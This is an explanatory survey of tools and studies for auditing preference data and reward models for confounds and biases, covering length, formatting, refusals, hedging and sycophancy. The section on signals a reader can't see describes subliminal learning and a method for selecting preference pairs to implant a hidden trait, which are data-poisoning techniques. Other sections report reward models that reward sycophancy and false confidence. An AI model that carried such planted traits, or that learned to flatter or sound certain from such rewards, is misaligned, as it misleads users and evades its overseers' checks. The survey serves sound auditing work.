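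| Dataset | Feature of the response | How often it occurs | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | 45% | +19% |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | 16% | −31% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | 9% | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | 9% | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | 23% | −14% |
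| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | 20% | −14% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | 18% | +10% |

LMArena's voters disfavor refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators disfavor compliance with harmful requests. Developers often mix such datasets, which gives a model trained on them contradictory signals. Whether the dislike of refusals is a confound depends on what the labels are for. It is part of what a leaderboard of user enjoyment measures, but it is a serious flaw in data meant to teach a model when to refuse. Movva and colleagues confirmed that high values of the refusal feature picked out pairs in which one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied.

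Movva and colleagues tested how much of the labels such features explain by using them to predict the winner. They computed the AUC, which is the probability that a model rates A's chances higher in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over five of the datasets, the features reached 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that the researchers trained on the same data. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A reward model therefore gains little from information outside WIMHF's list on LMArena, but most of what it learns from HH-RLHF is missing from the list. The missing part may be legitimate, such as whether an answer suits its prompt, or it may contain further confounds.

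Two checks compared the features with human judgment. Some of Community Alignment's annotators had explained their choices in writing. An AI judge matched 60.4% of 5,000 explanations to at least one of the four features active for the pair being explained, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features that significantly predicted the labels. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The raters judged the descriptions, so this check can't show that the descriptions are accurate.

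In the most practical test, Movva and colleagues relabelled up to 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, swapping the chosen and rejected responses, and trained a reward model on the result. They tested it on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must score the correct response above several others. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. The feature had evidently identified the examples that were lowering safety accuracy. The same swaps moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the leaderboard computed from LMArena votes, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gaining 112.

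### Writing candidate features as executable rules

A description such as "refuses the user's request" is open to interpretation, and the model that applies it can make mistakes. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method, avoids this by having a language model write each candidate confound as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Their main test case was MNLI, a dataset of premise and hypothesis sentence pairs labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. One candidate returns true when the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise.

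The method first has GPT-4o read small batches from a sample of 5,000 examples and suggest surface patterns that recur but aren't necessary for the task. GPT-4o doesn't see the labels, so it can't just make up a reason for each example's label. For MNLI, this produced 625 candidates, and removing those with near-identical descriptions left 395.

A second model, Qwen3-32B, then checks each rule's results on real examples against its description and sends faulty rules back to GPT-4o for rewriting. This left 301 rules, and merging those that had similar descriptions and were true for much the same examples left 172. Some errors survive. In film reviews, one rule was supposed to detect the word "favorite" near a negation, but its code accepts the letters "no" anywhere in the review, including inside "know" or "another", so in practice it detects little more than the word "favorite". An auditor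 can find such an error by reading the code, which isn't possible with an autoencoder feature.

For each pair of rule and label, the statistical stage counts the examples in a two-by-two table, with the rule true or false and the label present or absent. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least that uneven if the rule and the label were unrelated. UNMASK applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across all pairs and also requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5. It then repeats the test on a held-out 30% of the examples and keeps only the rules that pass again. It drops any rule that is true for more than 90% of a label's examples, because such a rule is probably part of the label's definition. UNMASK then selects the ten remaining rules with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision. The limit of ten is a setting and doesn't measure how many confounds MNLI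 contains.

### Checking the rules with edits

The remaining stages test whether a particular classifier uses the rules. A quick screen uses examples where a rule is true but its usual label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than when the rule is false. All ten rules passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa.

UNMASK then makes paired edits, in which GPT-4o rewrites an example so that the rule becomes false but the relationship between the sentences stays the same. UNMASK runs the rule again to confirm that it is now false, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the relationship is unchanged without seeing the original label. UNMASK counts a rule as exploited if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the label associated with the rule by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is significant at the 1% level.

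Nine of the ten rules held up for BERT but only six did for RoBERTa, so the screen alone would have been misleading about RoBERTa. Word overlap had the largest effect. When edits left the two sentences with at most two words in common, the probability of entailment fell by 15 points. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points.

The rule with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, was the only one to fail on both models. It matches examples with "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model exploits it. The principle is sound, but this example is weak support for it because the result is better read as inconclusive. The test used only 27 distinct examples, so it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect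 of the observed size, and the average drop of 7.4 points was larger than for two rules that passed on BERT.

A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The edits preserved the correct label in 94 cases and removed the feature in 98. However, UNMASK usually removes all the verified features in an example at once, so the measured drop is an upper bound on what any single feature contributes.

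CivilComments also made it possible to check discovered confounds against a known answer, because its makers had annotated mentions of eight demographic groups. Six of UNMASK's ten rules contained words for these groups. Together, the rules covered six of the eight groups, missing "male" and "female". The ten individual words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults and covered none of the groups.

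The outcome was the opposite for sentiment. On two collections of film reviews, UNMASK selected rules for words such as "superb" and "terrible", with odds ratios averaging about 5. Thirteen rules occurred often enough to test with edits, and none passed. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words express what the label measures. BERT may still use these words, because the edits had to keep the review's sentiment, so the rest of the text could supply the same information after the word was removed.

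### What the rules found in RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery and statistical stages on RewardBench 2, separately for each of its six parts. They did not test a reward model here, so the findings describe the benchmark's labels.

| Part | Feature | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Response longer than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
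| Safety | Refusal phrase after a request for personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Response much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

In the Focus part, long and heavily formatted responses tend to be the wrong ones. A reward model with the common bias toward long responses would lose points there, which may be useful in a benchmark, but one trained to penalize length would gain points without understanding the questions. The phrase in the Math part seems to be one that a particular source model often uses. In the Ties part, the names of the Hogwarts houses were associated with the chosen response at an odds ratio of 3.6, which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to the topic of particular questions.

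The Safety result is harder to classify. Refusing to reveal somebody's personal information is right, and a refusal normally contains a refusal phrase, but a reward model that merely scored apologies highly would also do well on these questions. Some of the rise to 46.2% in the relabelling experiment with LMArena's votes could therefore come from the model learning to reward apologetic wording. Comparing its scores for blunt and apologetic versions of the same refusal would separate the two explanations.

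In the last part, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. Either the labels carry no simple surface signal, or they carry one that the proposed rules couldn't express.

### Principles and personality traits

Some tools skip the code and ask a language model directly why one response won. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, named their method after constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles, the constitution, guides a model that gives feedback on responses. Their method works backwards from the feedback to a constitution c. It looks for the list of at most n principles that best allows a language model M to reproduce the original labels:

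maximise agreement(original labels, labels that M gives with c), with |c| ≤ n

The algorithm approximates this in five steps. A language model reads one pair at a time, is told which response won, and proposes principles such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles by their embeddings and keeps one from each group at random. The language model then applies every remaining principle to the pairs and votes for the first response, the second or neither. Finally, the algorithm discards principles that have more incorrect than correct votes or are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes.

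Because the language model sees the winner before it proposes a reason, it can rationalise a random label as easily as a meaningful one. The later votes are meant to catch this. Agreement with the labels can also mislead, since a language model already shares many common human preferences and would reproduce many labels without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed the labels of AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution, but with 66% of those on unseen pairs when given a constitution derived from 65 pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a poor score may also mean that the model couldn't follow unfamiliar principles.

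On a small artificial dataset built from rules such as "prefer cats over dogs", the method recovered principles close to those rules. But many different constitutions can fit the same labels about equally well, so the principles it returns are one possible explanation of the labels.

*Feedback Forensics* reuses parts of this algorithm to measure what its authors call personality: traits of a response other than capability, such as tone, formatting and confidence. Its default is a fixed list of traits, but users can turn on the discovery step of *Inverse Constitutional AI* to find new ones. For each trait, an AI annotator picks the response that shows it more. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, then compare these picks with the human choices using

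strength = κ × relevance

where relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator could pick one response, and κ (Cohen's kappa) is agreement beyond chance. With responses in random order, κ is 2p − 1 for an agreement rate of p. Suppose a trait is relevant to 40% of pairs, and the response with more of it wins 75% of those. Then κ is 0.5 and the strength is 0.2. Ignoring ties in the human votes, this is the share of all pairs in which the winner had more of the trait (30%) minus the share in which the loser did (10%).

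In 10,000 conversations from LMArena, structured formatting had the highest strength, at 0.17, followed by verbosity at 0.16 and factual correctness, as judged by the AI annotator, at 0.11. These figures aren't adjusted for length, so those for formatting and verbosity overlap. In MultiPref, where several kinds of annotator judged the same pairs, the strength of verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. Replacing human annotators with an AI judge would have slightly strengthened the association with length in this dataset.

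The tool can also compare models. Findeis and colleagues ran the same prompts through the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public and the experimental version that fell in the ranking once Arena controlled for sentiment. The experimental version was more verbose and more enthusiastic in nearly every pair, with strengths of 0.97 and 0.95. It would be impossible to tell from a preference dataset with responses from only these two models whether raters preferred length or enthusiasm.

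### Explaining the scores of a trained reward model

The methods above, apart from UNMASK's edits, explain labels. A tool can also search for features by querying a reward model. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose possible biases and repeatedly refine them. They report, for example, that a leading open reward model often favours redundant spacing, which few people would think to put on a checklist. They also present evidence that repeated refinement works better than generating many proposals at once and keeping the best.

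In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain a reward model's scores without a new search for every pair of responses. The explainer reads a prompt and two scored responses, then suggests what they call mechanisms, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". Another model tests each mechanism by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. Mechanisms that pass both tests become preferred examples for training the explainer further, and those that fail become rejected examples.

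On one of the three reward models tested, 48.4% of the trained explainer's mechanisms passed both tests on new pairs, compared with 35.6% of the explanations GPT-4o wrote without this training. More than half of the trained explainer's mechanisms still failed at least one test, so a language model's plausible explanations of what a reward model responds to are often wrong.

Passing isn't conclusive either. One of the paper's own examples tests the mechanism of answering directly before giving context, using the prompt "Why can cattle fly?" The lower-scoring response was muddled, saying that cattle have wings but can't fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit made the answer more direct, but it also made the correct part much clearer. Two AI judges rated such edits above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what was intended, which suggests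 that the judges can overlook this kind of side effect.

### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Input | Output | Check on its proposals | Code | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIMHF | Preference pairs | Up to 32 described features with changes in win rate | Fidelity on 300 new pairs, then regression on the labels | Public | Correctness, and whether a feature suits the prompt |
| UNMASK | Labelled texts, plus a classifier for the edits | True/false rules | Fisher's test, replication and paired edits | Public | Topic, tone and anything else that a short rule can't express |
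| Inverse Constitutional AI | Preference pairs with labels | A short list of principles | Agreement with labels on unseen pairs | Public | Rare or very specific features |
| Feedback Forensics | Pairs with labels or model names | A strength for each trait | Significance test for each trait | Public, with a web app | Traits outside the default list, unless discovery is on |
| RewardExplainer | Pairs scored by a reward model | Mechanisms for each pair | Edits in both directions | Anonymous copy, full release promised | Confounds in the labels that the reward model didn't learn |

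Movva and colleagues compared two of these tools directly, using ten features from WIMHF and ten principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI* for each of five datasets. After controlling for length, 43 of the 50 WIMHF features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. With both sets in the same regression, 34 features and 21 principles were significant, so each method found something the other had missed. On PKU-SafeRLHF the principles did better, with eight significant in the joint regression compared with four WIMHF features.

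In LMArena's data, the principles missed both the dislike of refusals and the preference for Markdown. *Feedback Forensics* easily caught the preference for Markdown with its fixed list, so it is worth running an ordinary checklist alongside any discovery tool. After that, WIMHF suits a preference dataset with many pairs when the auditor has no particular confound in mind. UNMASK suits traces of software, templates and layout, which a rule can describe exactly.

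### Incomplete descriptions and missing causes

A feature that predicts the labels may owe its effect to something that the tool can't represent. In Community Alignment, annotators tended to reject responses that brought up sustainability. After reading the pairs, Movva and colleagues attribute this to relevance, because the prompts hadn't asked about sustainability. A dislike of environmentalism seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators identify as centrist or left-leaning. WIMHF compares responses without looking at the prompt, so it can detect the topic but not whether the topic was relevant. A reward model could also miss the role of relevance and give a lower score to a response about sustainability even when the user had asked for one.

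Simple attempts to fix this by adding the prompt helped little. When Movva and colleagues added prompt-response interaction terms to the full embeddings, the AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674 on HH-RLHF, but by less than 0.01 on average.

The search method also limits which confounds an audit can find. An autoencoder with the standard 32 features merges or omits rare differences. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 128 features produced 72 that were distinct and well described, compared with 24 for the standard size, although a larger share of its features were redundant or poorly described. A language model that proposes rules can only propose patterns it recognises in a small batch of examples. An empty result from any of these tools is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean. An auditor can make it more informative by planting a known confound, such as a harmless phrase added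 to 5% of the chosen responses, and checking whether the tool finds it.

### Signals that a reader can't see in the text

All these tools depend on a confound corresponding to something describable in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe an exception in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers in the required format, then trained a second copy of the original model on the sequences. Asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Broadly harmful tendencies passed from one model to another in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

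Cloud and colleagues also found that language models couldn't reliably detect the trait in the data when asked to. The effect usually disappeared when the two models had different starting points, which suggests that the sequences carried statistical traces specific to one model rather than a hidden message about owls. WIMHF could hardly describe such a trace, and a language model that proposes rules or principles would have only numbers to work from. The record of which model wrote each response may be the only clue to the trait in the dataset.

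Later work has partly explained the effect but hasn't produced a simple test that needs only the text. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the effect largely to a few tokens at which models with different preferences would have continued differently. Ignoring those tokens during training removed most of the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. But finding the tokens requires access to the model that produced the data and to versions of it with other preferences.

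*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) describes a way to select pairs from an existing preference dataset so that a model trained on them acquires a chosen trait, such as answering in a language that doesn't occur in the selected data. The effect carried over to models with different architectures, so a shared starting point isn't always necessary. The selected pairs are unaltered, and inspecting them individually would reveal nothing wrong. An auditor who suspects such a signal can train one small model on the suspect data and another on a random sample of the same size from the full dataset, then compare how the two behave on prompts unrelated to either set.

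## Testing which features reward models and AI judges rely on

A reward model may ignore, copy or exaggerate a feature that predicts its training labels. It may also inherit preferences from the language model it was built on, which no analysis of the preference data would reveal. The auditor therefore has to score responses with the finished model to find out which features it relies on.

### Relating scores to features

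The cheapest test uses responses that already exist. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, which is unrelated to Scale AI's leaderboard, had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in HH-RLHF for 19 features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a regression to a reward model's scores:

r(t) = α + β₁f₁(t) + β₂f₂(t) + …

Here t is a prompt with its response, α is a separate constant for each prompt, and each f is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each β, called a feature imprint, is the number of points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same.

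They compared a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant before and after training on HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore moved the model in the intended direction, but eloquence still raised its scores.

The later version disagreed with the human labels on 26% of the pairs, including 8% that the earlier version had ranked correctly. Some of these disagreements probably come from poor labels. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs. In the rest, its ratings matched the human label for 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but for only 34% of those that both got wrong.

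A regression adjusts only for labelled features. If negative responses contain more typos and nobody has labelled typos, the sentiment coefficient will include the effect of typos. Sentiment could then appear to affect a reward model's scores even if it has no effect.

### Paired edits

A paired edit avoids this problem. For a reward model, the auditor usually has a language model rewrite the response, checks that the content is the same, and scores both versions with the same prompt. Averaged over many responses, the difference estimates

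effect = E[R(x, y with the feature) − R(x, y without it)]

where R is the reward model, x is the prompt and y is the response. The auditor then shows the same pairs to people. If a reward model prefers lists in the same cases as its intended users do, its preference for lists may not be a fault.

Checking that the rewrite has the same content as the original is the hard part. Revel and colleagues compared embeddings of the two, which catches large changes in meaning but can miss a small improvement in clarity. Formatting is easier to edit than most features because deleting bold marks leaves every word in place, whereas changing a paragraph's tone means writing new sentences.

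Language models also make changes that nobody asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it has been told to change. They had responses from HH-RLHF rewritten to reverse their sentiment, then rewritten again to restore it. Scores from the reward model ArmoRM did not return to their original distribution, which shows that the rewrites had changed more than sentiment.

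### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

RATE, the method that Reber and colleagues propose, compares the first rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, and leaves the original out of the comparison. Suppose a reward model gives 0.3 points for positive sentiment and 0.5 for the absence of typos:

| Version | Sentiment | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | Positive | No | 2.8 |
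| Second rewrite | Negative | No | 2.5 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives an effect of 0.8, most of which comes from the typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct 0.3, because neither has typos. If Re(y, 1) is a rewrite that adds the feature and Re(y, 0) one that removes it, the estimate for a response that starts without the feature is

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

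and for a response that starts with it

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

A single rewrite can even reverse the sign of an effect. If the original had been positive and full of typos, it would have scored 2.3 and its negative rewrite 2.5, so positive sentiment would seem to lower the score by 0.2 points. The two errors would cancel in a dataset with as many positive responses as negative ones and equally many typos in both. Auditors can't count on that balance, and many audits edit in only one direction.

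Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two main assumptions. First, the side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, the language model must be as likely to fix typos when it makes a text negative as when it makes it positive. Second, the side effects must add to the score independently of the target feature and of everything the rewrites leave unchanged. These conditions are sufficient, so imperfect rewrites can work in principle, but a particular audit may not meet them.

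The first assumption is doubtful for length. A language model told to lengthen an answer tends to add details, and when told to shorten it again, it removes details. The two versions differ in information as well as length, and the second rewrite does not correct this.

### Five features compared with human preference

The most direct comparison with human judgment comes from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They tested five features:

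- length
- structure, mainly the use of lists
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions each expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to amplify the feature, and then rewrote the result to reduce it. Following RATE, the researchers compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Paid participants judged the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers judged those for vagueness because they required expertise.

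They report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model scores the amplified version higher:

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[R(amplified) > R(base)]

Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree:

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[model prefers amplified] − 1[people prefer amplified]|

A model can match the human skew and still be badly miscalibrated if it prefers the amplified version as often as people do but in different pairs. The table shows averages for four reward models trained on the same Skywork preference data.

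| Feature | Skew of reward models | Skew of people | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |

The average miscalibration was 39.4%. On jargon, the reward models matched people's choices no better than chance. Two raters who independently picked the jargon version 47.5% and 20.9% of the time would disagree on 48.5% of pairs.

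Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices in these pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The model clearly favored the amplified features, which people slightly disfavored.

To look for the source, they examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. The jargon result fits the usual account of a confound: jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary data, so it wins slightly more than half the time. Once the edits separated jargon from expertise, people mostly rejected the jargon, but the reward models were nearly indifferent to it.

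The human ratings are less reliable for some features than for others. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among the three raters by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so the lowest possible value was 66.7%. Agreement on length was 71.9%, which means only about one pair in six was unanimous. Three people choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous on a quarter of pairs, although the option to declare a tie lowers that figure. Agreement on vagueness was 85.7%, so more than half the votes were unanimous.

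Their example of a longer answer also shows how hard it is to change only length. The short version states that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, so it also has more information and jargon.

### Retraining on edited examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. For each feature, they selected training pairs in which neither response had it, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary examples. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

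| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are statistically clear. Miscalibration rose for structure and sycophancy, though both increases could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute them to overcorrection, which is plausible because the new examples always put the feature in the rejected response and so train the model to penalize it everywhere. For structure, the models' skew already matched people's, so there was little to correct.

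### Newer reward models and length

Early studies, including Singhal and colleagues (2023), showed that many reward models favoured long responses. Developers have since tried to remove this preference, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested an older reward model based on the language model DeBERTa and four recent ones, including the top scorer on RewardBench 2 at the time.

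The length test used school mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. Each problem had an incorrect solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a verbose version of the correct one of about 477 words. A model that ignored length would pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one was concise or verbose. The second column below shows how accuracy changed when the correct solution was verbose, and the other columns show results from the same study.

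| Reward model | Change when the correct answer is verbose (points) | Correlation of score with length, RewardBench 2 | Loss when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Adopts the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | 0.61 | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | 0.47 | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | 0.30 | 23.1 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | 0.37 | 22.6 | 58% |
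| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | 0.27 | 27.1 | 31% |

DeBERTa relied on length to pick the correct solution. It was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when both solutions were short. All four newer models did worse with verbose solutions, and AllenAI's model fell from 81.2% to 56.2%.

Yet all five models' scores rose with length on RewardBench 2. This correlation combines different prompts and levels of quality, so it can be positive even if a model gives padded responses lower scores. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. An auditor who looked only at the overall correlation would conclude that the newer models still favour long responses and might add a length penalty, which would make the models' errors on the mathematics problems worse.

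In the mathematics test, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the verbose solutions in a single rewrite, so some of the penalty may reflect clumsy or mistaken additions rather than verbosity.

### Hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested hedging by placing "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the answer to a question. They argue that a reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible responses in this order:

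correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ incorrect but hedged ≥ incorrect

Under this order, a model may score a hedged correct answer below a confident correct one, but should still score it above a confident wrong one. Across four sets of questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged correct answer to the confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

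The models also mostly preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version in 0.7% of cases. The one clear exception was AllenAI's model, which preferred hedged wrong answers 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong options.

A language model trained on such rewards would learn to sound certain whether or not it was. The preference could come partly from the labels, since Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF's annotators disfavoured responses that expressed uncertainty. The test used a single hedging phrase, so the penalty may be larger or smaller for milder wording.

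### Agreement, answer order and familiar styles

To test reward models for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues selected questions on which each model gave the correct answer the highest score. They then added a wrong answer to the user's message, as in "I think the answer is…". The models switched to the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

In a second condition, the user suggested the right answer, so accuracy should have stayed at 100%. AllenAI's model scored 99.6%, so its 58% rate of adopting wrong answers is good evidence that it defers to the user. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to 60%, which suggests that almost any change to the prompt disturbs it, so its 63% rate is poor evidence of deference.

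Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favored sycophantic answers no more than people did, but they varied how warmly a response agreed with an opinion, whereas the results above come from varying whether it repeated a factual mistake. The two findings can both be true, because a reward model can score warm agreement much as people do and still score a mistaken answer above a correct one.

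Reward models can favour an answer because of its position in a list of options in the prompt, although they can't favour whichever response comes first, since they score one response at a time. Fein and colleagues found this position bias in all five models they tested. When they moved the correct answer through positions A to D, the standard deviation of accuracy ranged from under 1 point to nearly 28, depending on the model and the questions. DeBERTa preferred the last option. In a second format, which put the options in a sentence, most of the newer models preferred the first.

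The last bias they report is towards the style of particular language models. To measure how typical a response y is of a model m, they computed the log-probability that m assigns to it, per byte of text, and subtracted the median of the same quantity for the other models in a panel of ten:

Δ(m) = s(m) − median of s over the other models, with s(m) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y)

They then correlated Δ with the reward over 4,800 responses. For each reward model, the correlation averaged about 0.1 in absolute value across the ten language models, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, in either direction. Correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 would account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the rewards rank the responses. This is only an association, and some of it may be justified, because text that resembles a better model's writing may be better.

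### Implanting a format bias

The studies so far examine finished reward models, where the cause of a bias is hard to establish. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deliberately implanted biases. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every example that contained the format in question. They added a small number of pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the preferred one had bold type or a list, and trained a reward model on the mixture. They tested it on 200 similar pairs per format. An unbiased model should prefer the formatted version about half the time.

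| Share of added pairs | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The base dataset had about 72,000 pairs, so 0.7% is at most a few hundred pairs. These conditions were close to ideal for implanting a bias, because the deletions had left no examples in which a formatted response lost, and the test pairs were made the same way as the added ones. In an ordinary dataset, counterexamples would probably weaken the effect. The experiment still shows that an auditor can't dismiss a feature just because it is too rare to affect a feature-only baseline.

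Without any added pairs, the figure was 57.5%, so the reward model favoured bold type even though its preference data contained none, presumably because of the underlying language model. Deleting examples can also make a reward model less accurate, as it did in a related experiment where removing all pairs with bold or lists discarded 57% of the data.

With the same kind of test, Zhang and colleagues found that five of six existing open preference models chose the version with bold type 77% to 99% of the time. One of the five, OffsetBias, is a version of another, FsfairX, trained further on data meant to counter several other biases. The extra training lowered the preference for bold from 95.5% to 77.5% but raised the preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%, an early sign that correcting some biases can strengthen others.

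The biases also carried over to language models trained on the rewards. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used a lot of bold type and lists, used more of both after training with any of four reward models, including the one whose data contained no added pairs. Training methods that repeatedly generate and score new responses amplified the implanted formats more than training once on a fixed set of responses did.

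### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also do well on familiar data by remembering quirks of how somebody collected it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measure this for each preference pair as

memorisation = E[P(correct) | pair in the training data] − E[P(correct) | pair left out]

To estimate both terms, they trained the same small reward model on 25 subsets each of PRISM and Community Alignment, so that each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. They kept each user's pairs together so that the model couldn't learn a person's tastes from their other choices. They then looked for features that predicted which pairs the model had to memorise.

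In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of its many source models had written the two responses. The reward model learned to favour the style of some of them. It did badly on unseen pairs in which the response from a normally favoured model had lost, and it memorised such pairs when they were in its training data. People tended to prefer the same models, so this shortcut usually gives the right answer. It would fail when a generally weaker model writes the better response, or when a new model imitates a favoured style.

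In Community Alignment, which has a single source model, user characteristics were the second-strongest group of predictors. The reward model did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that this group didn't differ from other users in English proficiency or topics discussed. Nearly all of the group had joined in a second recruitment wave, added to reach less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward model memorised a trace of how the users were recruited. However, inconsistent labels from the second wave would produce the same pattern, because a model can memorise such labels but can't predict them on unseen pairs.

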